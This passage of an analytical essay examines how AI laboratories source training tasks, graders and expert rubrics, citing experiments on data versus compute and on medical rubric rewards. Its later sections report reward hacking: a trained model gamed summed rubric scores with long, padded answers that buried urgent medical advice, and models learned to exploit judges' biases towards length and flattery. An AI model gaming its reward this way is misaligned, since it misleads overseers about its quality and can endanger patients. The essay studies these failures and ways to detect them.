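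For security training, Xiaomi also used OSS-Fuzz, a source of tens of thousands of software bugs that people had confirmed by hand. The model has to produce an input that triggers a particular bug, and a simple program checks that the crash has the right type and location. Xiaomi preferred this check to a language-model judge, which gave different verdicts on the same answer.

More human design does not always help. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that adding human-designed visual demonstrations during fine-tuning made Moonshot's model generalize worse. The finding covers only demonstrations at that stage, so we can infer little from it about the value of human-written tasks or graders.

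### What the laboratories leave out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind generally publish nothing as detailed as DeepSeek's table of tasks. They do not usually disclose how many tasks they train on or discard, how many came from vendors, or how many hours experts spent on them. Barber and Denain report that laboratories are building more of their own environments, partly to keep competitors from learning their training priorities.

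Developers that disclose more also leave gaps. Xiaomi acknowledges using licensed vendor data but does not say how much, and Moonshot does not say how many experts annotated its questions. *Kimi K3* (2026) credits "refined training and data recipes" with part of that model's greater efficiency. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* gives a figure of 51.2 million sandboxes, the isolated computers in which agents work. Large infrastructure figures like this don't show how much human work was involved, because a laboratory can open a new sandbox for every attempt at the same task. Xiaomi, for example, makes about 25,000 attempts at 1,568 tasks in one training step.

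The laboratories that disclose the most may also have had the strongest reasons to automate. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger MiMo model. At the usual prices, that would buy only 1,300 to 13,000 expert tasks. A richer American laboratory could afford far more, so models may do less of the work there than the Chinese reports suggest. But American laboratories also have stronger models, which should be better at writing and checking tasks.

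### From writing tasks to building generators

In the training sets that laboratories describe, people have shifted from designing individual tasks to designing the systems that generate them. In 2025, Moonshot's staff were still writing instructions and rubrics. A year later, engineers at DeepSeek and Xiaomi were designing chains of agents, deciding what those agents should check and closing loopholes. An engineer who removes one kind of leak can improve thousands of tasks at once, so each hour of human work probably accomplishes much more than it did before.

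Mercor's payments to contractors grew quickly during the same period, so the total amount of human work is not necessarily shrinking. The most likely explanation is that laboratories are automating tasks that can be checked easily and reliably, while buying more expert work where such checks are hard to build. This fits the purchasable-input view fairly well, but testing it properly would require data on hours of human work, which no laboratory has published.

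Even DeepSeek's pipeline falls short of L3, the level on Yang and colleagues' scale at which tasks and environments arise without continued human design. It relies on employees and partners to notice where the model fails in real work. As the model improves, the failures they report should involve harder and more specialized tasks, much as SAM 3's annotators were left with the images that the model could not label.

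## Controlled experiments on data, model design and compute

DeepSeek credits better tasks for most of its recent post-training gains, but it also changed the base model and used more compute. A controlled experiment changes one of these and keeps the others fixed. Researchers have run several, on both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

### Seven model designs and seven collections of text

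In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge suggested testing old and new model designs on old and new data. Dwarkesh Patel published an experiment of this kind in 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers picked one openly published model recipe and one public corpus (a collection of text). A recipe covers the network's design, the procedure that adjusts its weights, and settings such as the learning rate. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest corpus is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The latest is UltraFineWeb, a far larger corpus that a trained classifier helped filter.

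The researchers trained small models from scratch on combinations of these recipes and corpora at five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). They estimated compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. A fixed amount of compute can train a small model on a lot of text or a larger one on less, so they tried several model sizes at each budget and kept the best. All runs used the same tokenizer, context length and batch size. At 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, they trained all 49 combinations of the seven recipes and seven corpora.

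Pretraining researchers usually compare models by how well they predict unseen text, but that only works if the models were trained on the same corpus. This study instead used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvements in data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and six years of improvements in recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

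### How to read a compute multiplier

These factors are compute multipliers, which the researchers read off curves. For example, the 2019 recipe on the 2019 corpus might score 45 with 10^19 FLOP. The researchers would then keep the recipe, switch to the 2025 corpus, and plot the score at each of the five budgets. If the new curve first reaches 45 at 8.3 × 10^17 FLOP, the multiplier is 10^19 / (8.3 × 10^17) ≈ 12. No run used exactly that budget, so the researchers interpolate between the runs on either side.

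Because multipliers compound, dividing 12.0 by 3.7 exaggerates data's lead. A factor of 12.0 is 3.6 doublings and a factor of 3.7 is 1.9, so data accounts for about two-thirds of the total.

A multiplier can also change with scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer's multiplier was 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continued to 10^23 FLOP, the total gain would exceed 20,000, but that extrapolates five orders of magnitude beyond the largest run. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so Patel's grid starts after this change and doesn't count it as a gain from model design.

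The researchers also asked whether new recipes need new data to work. They fitted the 49 scores with a simple sum:

score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the corpus.

An additive model predicts, for example, that if a better corpus adds 6 points and a better recipe adds 2, using both adds 8. This model explained 88% of the variance in the scores. The other 12% comes from interactions and noise, which the researchers can't separate because they trained each combination only once.

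The gains in compute overlap more than this suggests. If they were independent, the 2025 recipe on the 2025 corpus would need 12.0 × 3.7 ≈ 44 times less compute than the 2019 recipe on the 2019 corpus. The researchers measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. The test may partly explain the difference, since very small models score close to chance on multiple-choice questions, which makes improvements from a better recipe or corpus hard to detect.

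### Filtered web pages and expert work

At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, 10^19 FLOP trains a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. That is less text than OpenWebText contains, so even the oldest corpus probably didn't run out. The grid therefore measures the benefit of better text but provides little evidence about the benefit of more text, which matters a great deal to laboratories that train on trillions of tokens.

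Patel expects data quality to matter less for larger models. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad pages, while a large one may learn more from a bigger and messier collection. Many changes in model design were meant to keep very large training runs from failing and have almost no value in small ones. For comparison, Epoch AI's best guess for all software progress in training, including reinforcement learning and other post-training, is about 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 50. The grid probably can't measure most of the progress at leading laboratories.

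Models trained on The Pile, whose 22 sources include medical papers, legal opinions and patents, did much worse on OLMES than models trained on OpenWebText. The researchers think this is because OLMES mostly tests ordinary web English. If they are right, it would also fail to measure most of the value of training text written by lawyers or doctors.

The grid is good evidence that data mattered, at least for small models, but very weak evidence that expert labour did. Most of the corpora are selections from the same public web scrape, and nobody commissioned specialists to write text for them. The later ones improved largely because engineers trained classifiers to predict which pages would help a model. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that automated researchers could make this kind of progress too, by training on different selections and seeing which works best. The grid leaves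 out material from paid experts, text generated by models, and everything after pretraining, which is where laboratories use most of the expert work they buy.

### Reasoning without worked examples

A more direct test of whether a model needs human examples is to train it without them, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company skipped supervised fine-tuning and trained its pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base using reinforcement learning with GRPO, in which the model made 16 attempts at each question. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The training took 10,400 steps, about 5.3 million attempts and 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $202,000.

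No one showed the model how to reason during this stage, but it began to write longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches. This is strong evidence that models don't need human demonstrations to become good at competition mathematics.

A lot of human work remained, though. The base model had learned from an enormous amount of human writing. DeepSeek then gave it these questions:

- 26,000 mathematics problems from exams and competitions, with reference answers
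- 17,000 programming competition problems and 8,000 bugs from GitHub, with tests
- 22,000 multiple-choice science questions
- 15,000 logic problems, some of which a program generated

That makes 88,000 questions, but the true number may be higher. DeepSeek reports 32 questions per step and 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000. Engineers also wrote rules for checking the answers and a short template instructing the model to reason before answering. They left out mathematical proofs because they couldn't grade them reliably, and they didn't use a neural network as the grader, to avoid reward hacking.

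Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) concluded in the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that the key was hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough compute, not large-scale human annotation. But environment companies now sell hard questions and reliable verifiers. DeepSeek could get them cheaply because mathematicians and programmers had been writing competition problems for decades. Audits and contract negotiations have no comparable archive of problems with answers that a program can check.

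DeepSeek also had no proper control, because it did not train the same base model on human solutions with the same compute. The closest comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1, the model DeepSeek built for release. For R1, annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model produced more examples in that style, and people checked them. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand of these examples and then alternated between reinforcement learning and further fine-tuning.

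| Model | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | Preferred answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after fine-tuning on the edited examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 after reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 after a second round of fine-tuning | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

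The extra work raised the AIME score by only 1.9 points, but it made the model far better at following instructions and at writing answers that judges preferred. Human examples and preferences seem to have mattered most where no simple program could check the answer. The models also received different amounts of reinforcement learning, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the examples.

### Four hundred environments against three times the compute

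R1-Zero's results don't show how much the choice of problems matters. To test this, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, built 400 environments by hand. Each is much simpler than a cloned spreadsheet program. It generates unlimited problems of one type, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and checks the answers. Once the model gets at least 90% of the hardest current problems right, the environment generates harder ones.

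Much of the human knowledge went into making answers easy to check. In one environment, the program picks a function, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative to integrate. The original function is the answer, so the program never has to solve an integral.

Zeng and colleagues started with a model of 1.5 billion parameters that another team had trained for over 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems, until it had almost stopped improving. They compared two ways to continue:

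| Further training | GPU-hours | Average gain on six reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| The original problems | 3,600 | 0.49 points |
| The 400 new environments | 1,100 | 3.37 points |

The new environments produced about seven times the gain of the original problems with less than a third of the compute. This is one of the best results for the hand-engineering view because it directly compares human design with extra compute. But the original problems were a weak baseline, since the model had already learned most of what it could from them. The environments were also new, came in many types, and adapted in difficulty to the model, so they differed from the original problems in several ways at once.

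Two further experiments by Zeng and colleagues separate some of these factors. In the first, they trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments with the same training setup, then tested them on 50 unseen environments. Every model did better with more training environments. Even a single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the gain must have come from the variety of environments. In the second, they used the same 256 environments but fixed the range of difficulty in advance, and the models did worse.

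They also argue that their approach is far cheaper than a set of 103,000 mathematics problems that took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours to build. Their environments beat that set by about 2 points in the same training setup. But they give no cost for their own labour. A budget of $138,000 for 400 environments would be $345 each, enough for a few hours of a skilled programmer's time. They describe the effort as substantial, and the language models they tried in 2025 could not build environments of the same quality without help.

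Still, they did this work once, and anyone can now generate as many problems as they like. That suits the purchasable-input view quite well.

### Where the curves flatten

If more compute eventually stops helping, a laboratory has to change something else. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out where that happens. They measured the pass rate R on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems and fitted it to an S-shaped curve:

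R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

Here C is compute, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose R₀ is 0.30, A is 0.61, B is 2 and C_mid is 5,000 GPU-hours. After 5,000 hours the model passes 0.30 + 0.31/2 ≈ 46% of the problems. Doubling the compute raises this to 55%, and doubling it again raises it to 59%. A further fivefold increase, to 100,000 hours, adds less than 2 points.

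Real runs followed such curves closely. Khatri and colleagues combined the best existing methods into a recipe called ScaleRL, fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and accurately predicted its results up to 100,000. So the curves do flatten, and they can flatten at different heights. Three identical runs suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 in the ceiling, and several changes moved it by more than that or consistently raised it:

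- A more precise number format in the network's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison.
- Two newer loss functions, the formulas that turn rewards into updates, had much higher ceilings than the one from *DAPO*.
- Larger batches and a longer limit on the model's reasoning slowed early progress but led to a higher ceiling.
- A larger model overtook the final score of one with 8 billion parameters using a sixth of the compute for reinforcement learning.

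Other choices mostly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling. Khatri and colleagues put the curriculum in this group, though their results are mixed. Dropping problems once the model solved them in 90% of attempts raised the ceiling in an early comparison, but removing that rule from the finished recipe made little difference.

A laboratory whose model had stalled at 0.52 might have concluded that it needed better problems, even though changing the number format, a small software fix, would have raised the ceiling by 9 points on the same problems.

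However, the experiment can't show how much the ceiling would rise with better problems. Nearly all the runs repeatedly used the same 53,000 mathematics problems, and the formula assumes a fixed model and fixed data. The most important missing variable for someone deciding whether to buy more tasks is the amount of training data, which Khatri and colleagues leave to future work.

A year later, in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared this curve with a simpler rule that each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, using nearly twice the compute. When they trained a model on 48,000 mathematics problems, its scores kept rising at close to the rate the simpler rule predicted. When they added 5,000 programming problems, the scores levelled off as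 the S-shaped curve predicted. They ran each setup only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that both formulas fit well over a short range. So steady gains, such as those Meta reported for its Muse Spark model, are weak evidence that a ceiling is far away.

### Different tasks at the same compute

Several experiments in 2026 varied the tasks. Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Less*, did so on a small scale for the data company Snorkel AI. They wrote programs to generate problems about counting, graphs and positions on a grid, and rated each problem's difficulty by how many of ten existing models solved it. They then trained a model of 4 billion parameters on 100, 200 or 500 problems. Some sets were all easy, and others were an even mix of easy, medium and hard. In the best case, training on 100 mixed problems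 worked as well as training on 500 easy ones. The harder problems also differed in size and type, so difficulty may not fully explain the result.

For agents, which work through many steps with software tools, the variety of environments seems to matter more than the number of tasks. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three ways to expand a training set: adding environments, adding tasks, or adding attempts at each task. In the first two comparisons, every run had 256,000 pairings of a task with an environment, eight attempts at each, and 1,000 updates. Adding environments helped most and adding attempts helped least at all three model sizes. Adding tasks helped little without enough different environments. The paper's explanation is that a new environment brings new actions and new kinds of feedback, while a new task in a familiar environment changes only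 the goal.

A larger study from Apple supports the same conclusion. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) trained 849 models on subsets of 458,752 generated tasks. They separately controlled the variety of tools, the variety of databases and the number of tasks. As the data budget grew, adding new tools and databases became more effective than adding tasks, and more complex data brought larger gains. They used these results to choose a training set, and on four benchmarks the resulting agents beat models trained on earlier synthetic collections.

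If this holds for the environments that laboratories buy, another thousand tasks in the same spreadsheet clone may add much less than a new program would. That would also favour automation, because Szot and colleagues used a generator to produce their variety.

But adding environments doesn't always help. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) reports experiments on agents that work with both images and text. Each environment supplied 256 training samples, so total training data grew with the number of environments. The success rate on familiar environments peaked at 66.3% with 40 environments and fell to 42.1% with 160. On unfamiliar ones, it peaked at 36.4% with 60 and fell to 23.6% with 160. A method that selected a better training mixture outperformed training on everything.

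The difference probably comes from which environments the researchers added. A badly matched or faulty environment can waste training or teach habits that hurt performance on other tasks. Training therefore requires choosing environments as well as building them, though in this case an algorithm chose them.

The number of different problems in each batch matters much less. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that with a fixed number of GPUs, results depend more on how many attempts the model makes at each problem. Khatri and colleagues kept the batch size constant and saw almost no change when they varied the balance between problems and attempts per problem. These results concern how to divide one batch, so a laboratory could still benefit from having more problems over a whole run.

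### Varying who writes the tasks

All these experiments vary the number, difficulty or variety of tasks, but not who writes them, which is what the two camps disagree about. The tasks come from programs, public archives or researchers, and the models are much smaller than the best ones now in use.

The missing experiment would train several copies of one frontier model on one kind of professional work, such as reviewing contracts. Lawyers would write 5,000 tasks for the first copy without help from a language model, and a strong model would write 5,000 for the second. A third copy could train on machine-written tasks that lawyers had only corrected. The sets would need similar pass rates and equally reliable graders, since otherwise a difference in quality control could be mistaken for a difference in expertise. The final test would have to come from someone other than the lawyers or the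 model that wrote the tasks, and might use real contracts whose problems later came to light.

The laboratory would train each copy with several amounts of compute and plot score against compute. If the machine-written tasks eventually produced the same score but needed three times the compute, the lawyers' work would have a compute multiplier of three, and the laboratory could compare their fees with the cost of the extra chips. That result would support the purchasable-input view. If the curve for the machine-written tasks instead flattened at a lower score, extra compute would not make up for the missing expertise, and this would be the best evidence yet for the hand-engineering view.

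A large laboratory could afford this. At Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 of compute per task, one full run on 5,000 tasks would cost $12 million. Comparing only the lawyers' tasks with the model's, with three runs of each, would cost $72 million in compute. The lawyers would add about $5 million if each of their tasks cost $1,000. The total is about 0.4% of the $19 billion that Barber and Denain give for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026. Laboratories may already have run smaller versions privately to decide what to buy.

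## Experiments with rubrics written by experts and by models

Several teams have run part of this experiment in medicine. They keep the questions fixed and vary who writes the grading criteria.

### How criteria become a reward

There is no universal test for a good legal brief, because its quality depends on its context, goals and audience, The Verge reported in *Feeding the machine* (2025). The same problem applies to medical advice and research reports. AI labs therefore pay professionals to write rubrics, whose criteria a judging model can check one at a time. Rubric writers told The Verge that refining one can take 10 hours or more, and people in the data industry said labs order tens to hundreds of thousands for a single training run. At 10 hours each, 20,000 rubrics would take about 100 people a year of full-time work.

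Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if it describes something the answer should avoid. The judge's verdict is 1 if the answer fits the description and 0 if it doesn't. The usual reward, in the form that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives, is

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (sum of the positive weights),

where each w is a weight and each s a verdict. A negative result counts as 0.

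Suppose a parent asks what to do about a three-week-old baby with a temperature of 38.5 °C, and the model writes four answers:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says a doctor must see the baby today | +5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lists danger signs, such as trouble breathing | +3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains how to keep the baby feeding | +2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suggests giving ibuprofen at home | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
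| **Reward** | | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The positive weights add up to 10, so A scores (5 + 3) / 10 = 0.8 and D scores (3 + 2 − 4) / 10 = 0.1. GRPO then subtracts the group's average, 0.475, from each score. C scores the same as B even though it leaves out B's advice that the parent see a doctor, and training makes both slightly more likely.

### HealthBench and its judge

Most of these experiments use HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for grading answers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. That is about ten per conversation, and each is worth between −10 and +10 points. For example, if a user asks about an unresponsive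 neighbour, an answer earns points for advice to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and it is also graded on 16 other criteria.

GPT-4.1 judges the answers. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians' using macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to identifying the criteria an answer meets and those it misses. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* notes that the results ranged from 0.56 to 0.73. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on 3,000 of the physicians' verdicts. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, higher than the 0.681 they scored against one another.

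Matching doctors is a fairly low standard here, because doctors often disagree. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of 911 criteria. Chance alone would have produced agreement on about half, so their kappa was 0.512, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that differences between physicians and between criteria left 81.8% of the variation unexplained. Some criteria are much clearer. *Addressing benchmarking gaps* used 197 test items on which two physicians almost always agreed, and GPT-4.1 matched the final human verdict on 95.9% of them.

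### Simple ratings against rubrics

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether rubrics make better rewards than a judge's overall impression. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 HealthBench questions, with 16 attempts at each, and tested it on 1,000 others. In the rubric runs below, the judge read all the criteria and gave one rating from 1 to 10, instead of scoring each criterion separately.

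| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Experts' answers, which the model imitated | 20.4 |
| Judge's rating with no rubric | 23.9 |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric a model wrote unaided | 32.0 |
| Rubric physicians wrote | 34.8 |
| Rubric a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

Rubrics that a model wrote without help improved scores by 8.1 points over simple ratings, about three-quarters of the 10.9-point gain from physicians' rubrics. HealthBench's physicians also wrote the test criteria, which gave their rubrics an advantage. Even so, their rubrics did no better than those a model wrote from reference answers, and the 1.1-point difference between the two is too small to show that either is better.

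Gunjal and colleagues, who work for Scale AI, a company that sells expert guidance, call such guidance crucial. Their results support a weaker claim. When several models wrote rubrics without reference answers, GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2, only 0.6 below the score from physicians' rubrics. Writing rubrics from reference answers saves less expert time than it might seem to, because somebody still has to write or approve an answer to every question.

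*RubricHub* (2026) describes a later pipeline whose model-written rubrics trained better models than Gunjal and colleagues' original set did. Gunjal and colleagues got poor results with one generic list of criteria for every question, but other researchers have since had more success with reusable criteria matched to each question.

### What physicians' corrections added

In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of expert time. They collected 7,034 real medical questions, each with two answers from different models. Three physicians independently chose the better answer, and GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric to fit the majority's choice. One physician then corrected the draft and another audited the result. About three-quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round, and none needed more than three rounds.

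The team then looked for patterns in the corrected rubrics and worked with physicians to condense them into 119 reusable principles. One principle, for questions that only an examination could settle, is to state that limit and avoid a definite diagnosis. GPT-5.1 could pick the principles that suited a new question and turn them into a rubric without a physician. Lyu and colleagues trained a model of 4 billion parameters on each kind of rubric:

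| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | Safety and ethics (LLMEval-Med) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 40.6 | 5.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 46.9 | 21.2 | 85.3 |
| Drafts corrected by physicians | 51.0 | 22.9 | 81.7 |
| Rubrics from the 119 principles | 51.1 | 24.4 | 80.7 |
| The same, with 16,872 more questions | 52.9 | 27.2 | 87.2 |

Correcting the rubrics added 4.1 points on HealthBench but only 1.7 on its harder questions, and the uncorrected drafts did better on safety and ethics. The drafts also drew on expert input, because GPT-5.1 was given the physicians' preferred answer. The experiment therefore measures the value of correcting a rubric and probably understates the physicians' total contribution.

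This work took 111 physicians a total of 632.2 hours and cost $15,173, or about 5.4 minutes and $2.16 a question. That is quick for choosing between answers and checking a rubric. If each rubric had taken the 10 hours that The Verge heard about, the total would have been more than 70,000 hours.

Once the principles existed, adding questions improved the model without taking more physician time. Lyu and colleagues also fixed the training compute and varied the number of questions from 1,000 to 20,000. More questions always helped, although the gains shrank. A laboratory with a limited budget for doctors might therefore do better to cover many questions adequately than to perfect each rubric. *Health-SCORE* (2026) supports this approach. It selects relevant criteria from a reusable set, and models trained this way beat those trained on model-generated rubrics and were competitive with those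 trained on physicians' rubrics for each conversation.

Experts seem to contribute most by adding specific or demanding criteria. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that a 14-billion-parameter model working alone missed much of the clinical detail in human-written rubrics, but did better when shown rubrics for similar questions. According to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), automatic rubrics tend to emphasise general qualities such as clarity and neglect what is critical to the task. *RUBAS* (2026), on the safety of AI agents, compared a human-revised rubric with versions by three recent models. All gave broadly similar scores, but the human-revised rubric was generally stricter.

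### Higher scores and worse answers

HealthBench scores may overstate all these gains. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a 4-billion-parameter model on *RubricHub*'s medical rubrics and graded it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The model's score on criteria written for each conversation, which the paper calls coverage, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on criteria that physicians had agreed on more widely, which the paper calls appropriateness, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

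The model's answers became four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text. Two judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of medical comparisons. Physicians wrote both sets of test criteria, so expert authorship alone doesn't stop a summed score from rising as answers get worse.

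Cutting the answers by 42% left appropriateness unchanged, so length was not the underlying problem. The researchers mostly blame the practice of adding up rubric points, because easy points can make up for missing the one that matters, as with answer C above. They checked this by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

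To remedy this, they group the criteria and award a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in the group. In the fever example, the advice to see a doctor and the warning against ibuprofen could form one group worth 5 + 4 = 9 points, and the other two criteria a second group worth 5. B would then earn 9/14 ≈ 0.64 and C only 5/14 ≈ 0.36. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the lost appropriateness. The full method also cancels a group's points for specified failures, such as delaying urgent care. It raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0, but the untrained model's answers were still far more appropriate. A third of Mehta and Chen's reward depends on meeting every criterion, which is a milder safeguard.

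A rubric can also fail to penalize the faults that make an answer bad. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) notes that most of the weight in *RubricHub* falls on things to include. After training on it, answers met 15.0 percentage points more of those criteria, but 3.2 points fewer of the criteria for things to avoid. However, *RubricHub* reports higher scores after training without penalties, and Gunjal and colleagues found that removing penalties made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models write poor penalties because anticipating serious mistakes takes experience. If so, writing penalties is a good use of an expert's time.

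Stronger judges do not solve the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), leading models given the rubric preferred the trained medical model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges of the same class without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%.

Weaker judges add errors of their own. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Noise mostly averages out over many attempts, but the model can learn to exploit a bias towards long answers, flattery or self-praise. To detect this, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger model from another family. A constant gap between their scores may just mean that one judge is more lenient, but a growing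 gap suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge's biases.

### Scores of current models

OpenAI now adjusts HealthBench scores for length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria. On the main test, OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and gives shorter answers a matching bonus. The adjusted scores are:

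| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

The Consensus test uses criteria that at least two physicians validated. The Professional test covers clinicians' own uses of AI, and the software company Vellum lists adjusted scores on it of 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 56.6 for Fable 5.1.

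Unadjusted scores are hard to compare across years. In 2025, OpenAI reported a score of 67.2 on the main test for the reasoning version of GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra's unadjusted score is 56.9, and its answers average 1,760 characters. The newer model is unlikely to be much worse at medicine, so shorter answers probably account for much of the drop.

The Consensus criteria now barely distinguish between leading models, and GPT-5 had already scored 95.7 on them. OpenAI thinks the main test is also close to a ceiling set by noise, and recommends the Professional version. Training has the same problem. GRPO compares the summed scores of a group of answers, so a criterion that every answer meets has no effect on the comparison. Someone then has to write harder criteria or find harder questions.

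### How much expert time the gains required

In medicine, small models needed little expert labor. Gunjal and colleagues got most of their improvement over simple ratings without expert-written rubrics or reference answers. Lyu and colleagues used 632 hours of physicians' time on 7,034 questions, then reused the results on 16,872 more. Running the judge can also be cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a judging cost of about $12 for a small experiment with 402 expert-annotated prompts.

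These results are good evidence that experts don't have to write a rubric for every item. Reference answers help, but a reusable set of criteria seems to work about as well and takes much less work per question. Experts are harder to replace when checking the trained model. Without the physicians' wider criteria, the developers of the model that wrote 11,000 characters about a fever could have reported a 5.5-point improvement. Such checks need far fewer items than training does, but they must stay out of the training data and become more demanding as models improve.

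It is less clear that the largest laboratories can reduce their use of experts in the same way. GPT-5.1 wrote rubrics for a 4-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote them for a 7-billion-parameter model, so much stronger models supplied some of the knowledge that experts otherwise would have. A laboratory training the strongest model has no stronger one to write its rubrics. Its model may still be better at judging answers than at writing them, but experts would have to supply any criteria it misses. That may be one reason laboratories were still ordering so many rubrics from professionals at the end of 2025.

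## Evidence on whether training transfers to untrained tasks

The physicians who worked with Lyu and colleagues spent 632 hours on medical questions. A laboratory that also wants its model to prepare tax returns and assess insurance claims has to pay accountants and claims adjusters for similar work, unless training on one kind of work improves the others. Suppose it wants to cover 1,000 skills at 500 tasks each. Without transfer, it needs 500,000 tasks, plus more whenever customers want something new. If training on 100 of the skills improved the other 900 enough, it would need only 50,000 tasks and could then stop buying more.

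### Patel's dilemma

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that the labs' purchases of training material pose a dilemma. If models will soon learn on the job by themselves, it is pointless to teach them Excel in advance. If they won't, human-level AI is not close, because people don't have to rehearse every program they might use.

Patel illustrated this with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that her work involved looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel objected that a company would lose money building one training pipeline for the way a particular laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the biologist's next small task. He argued that employers value people because they learn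 such tasks without a pipeline.

The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a purchase is little evidence of the buyer's long-term expectations. A laboratory that expects models to learn on the job in three years can still make money this year from a model that is good at spreadsheets. The purchases are decent evidence that laboratories did not expect such learning within the useful life of their next few models, which is a matter of months.

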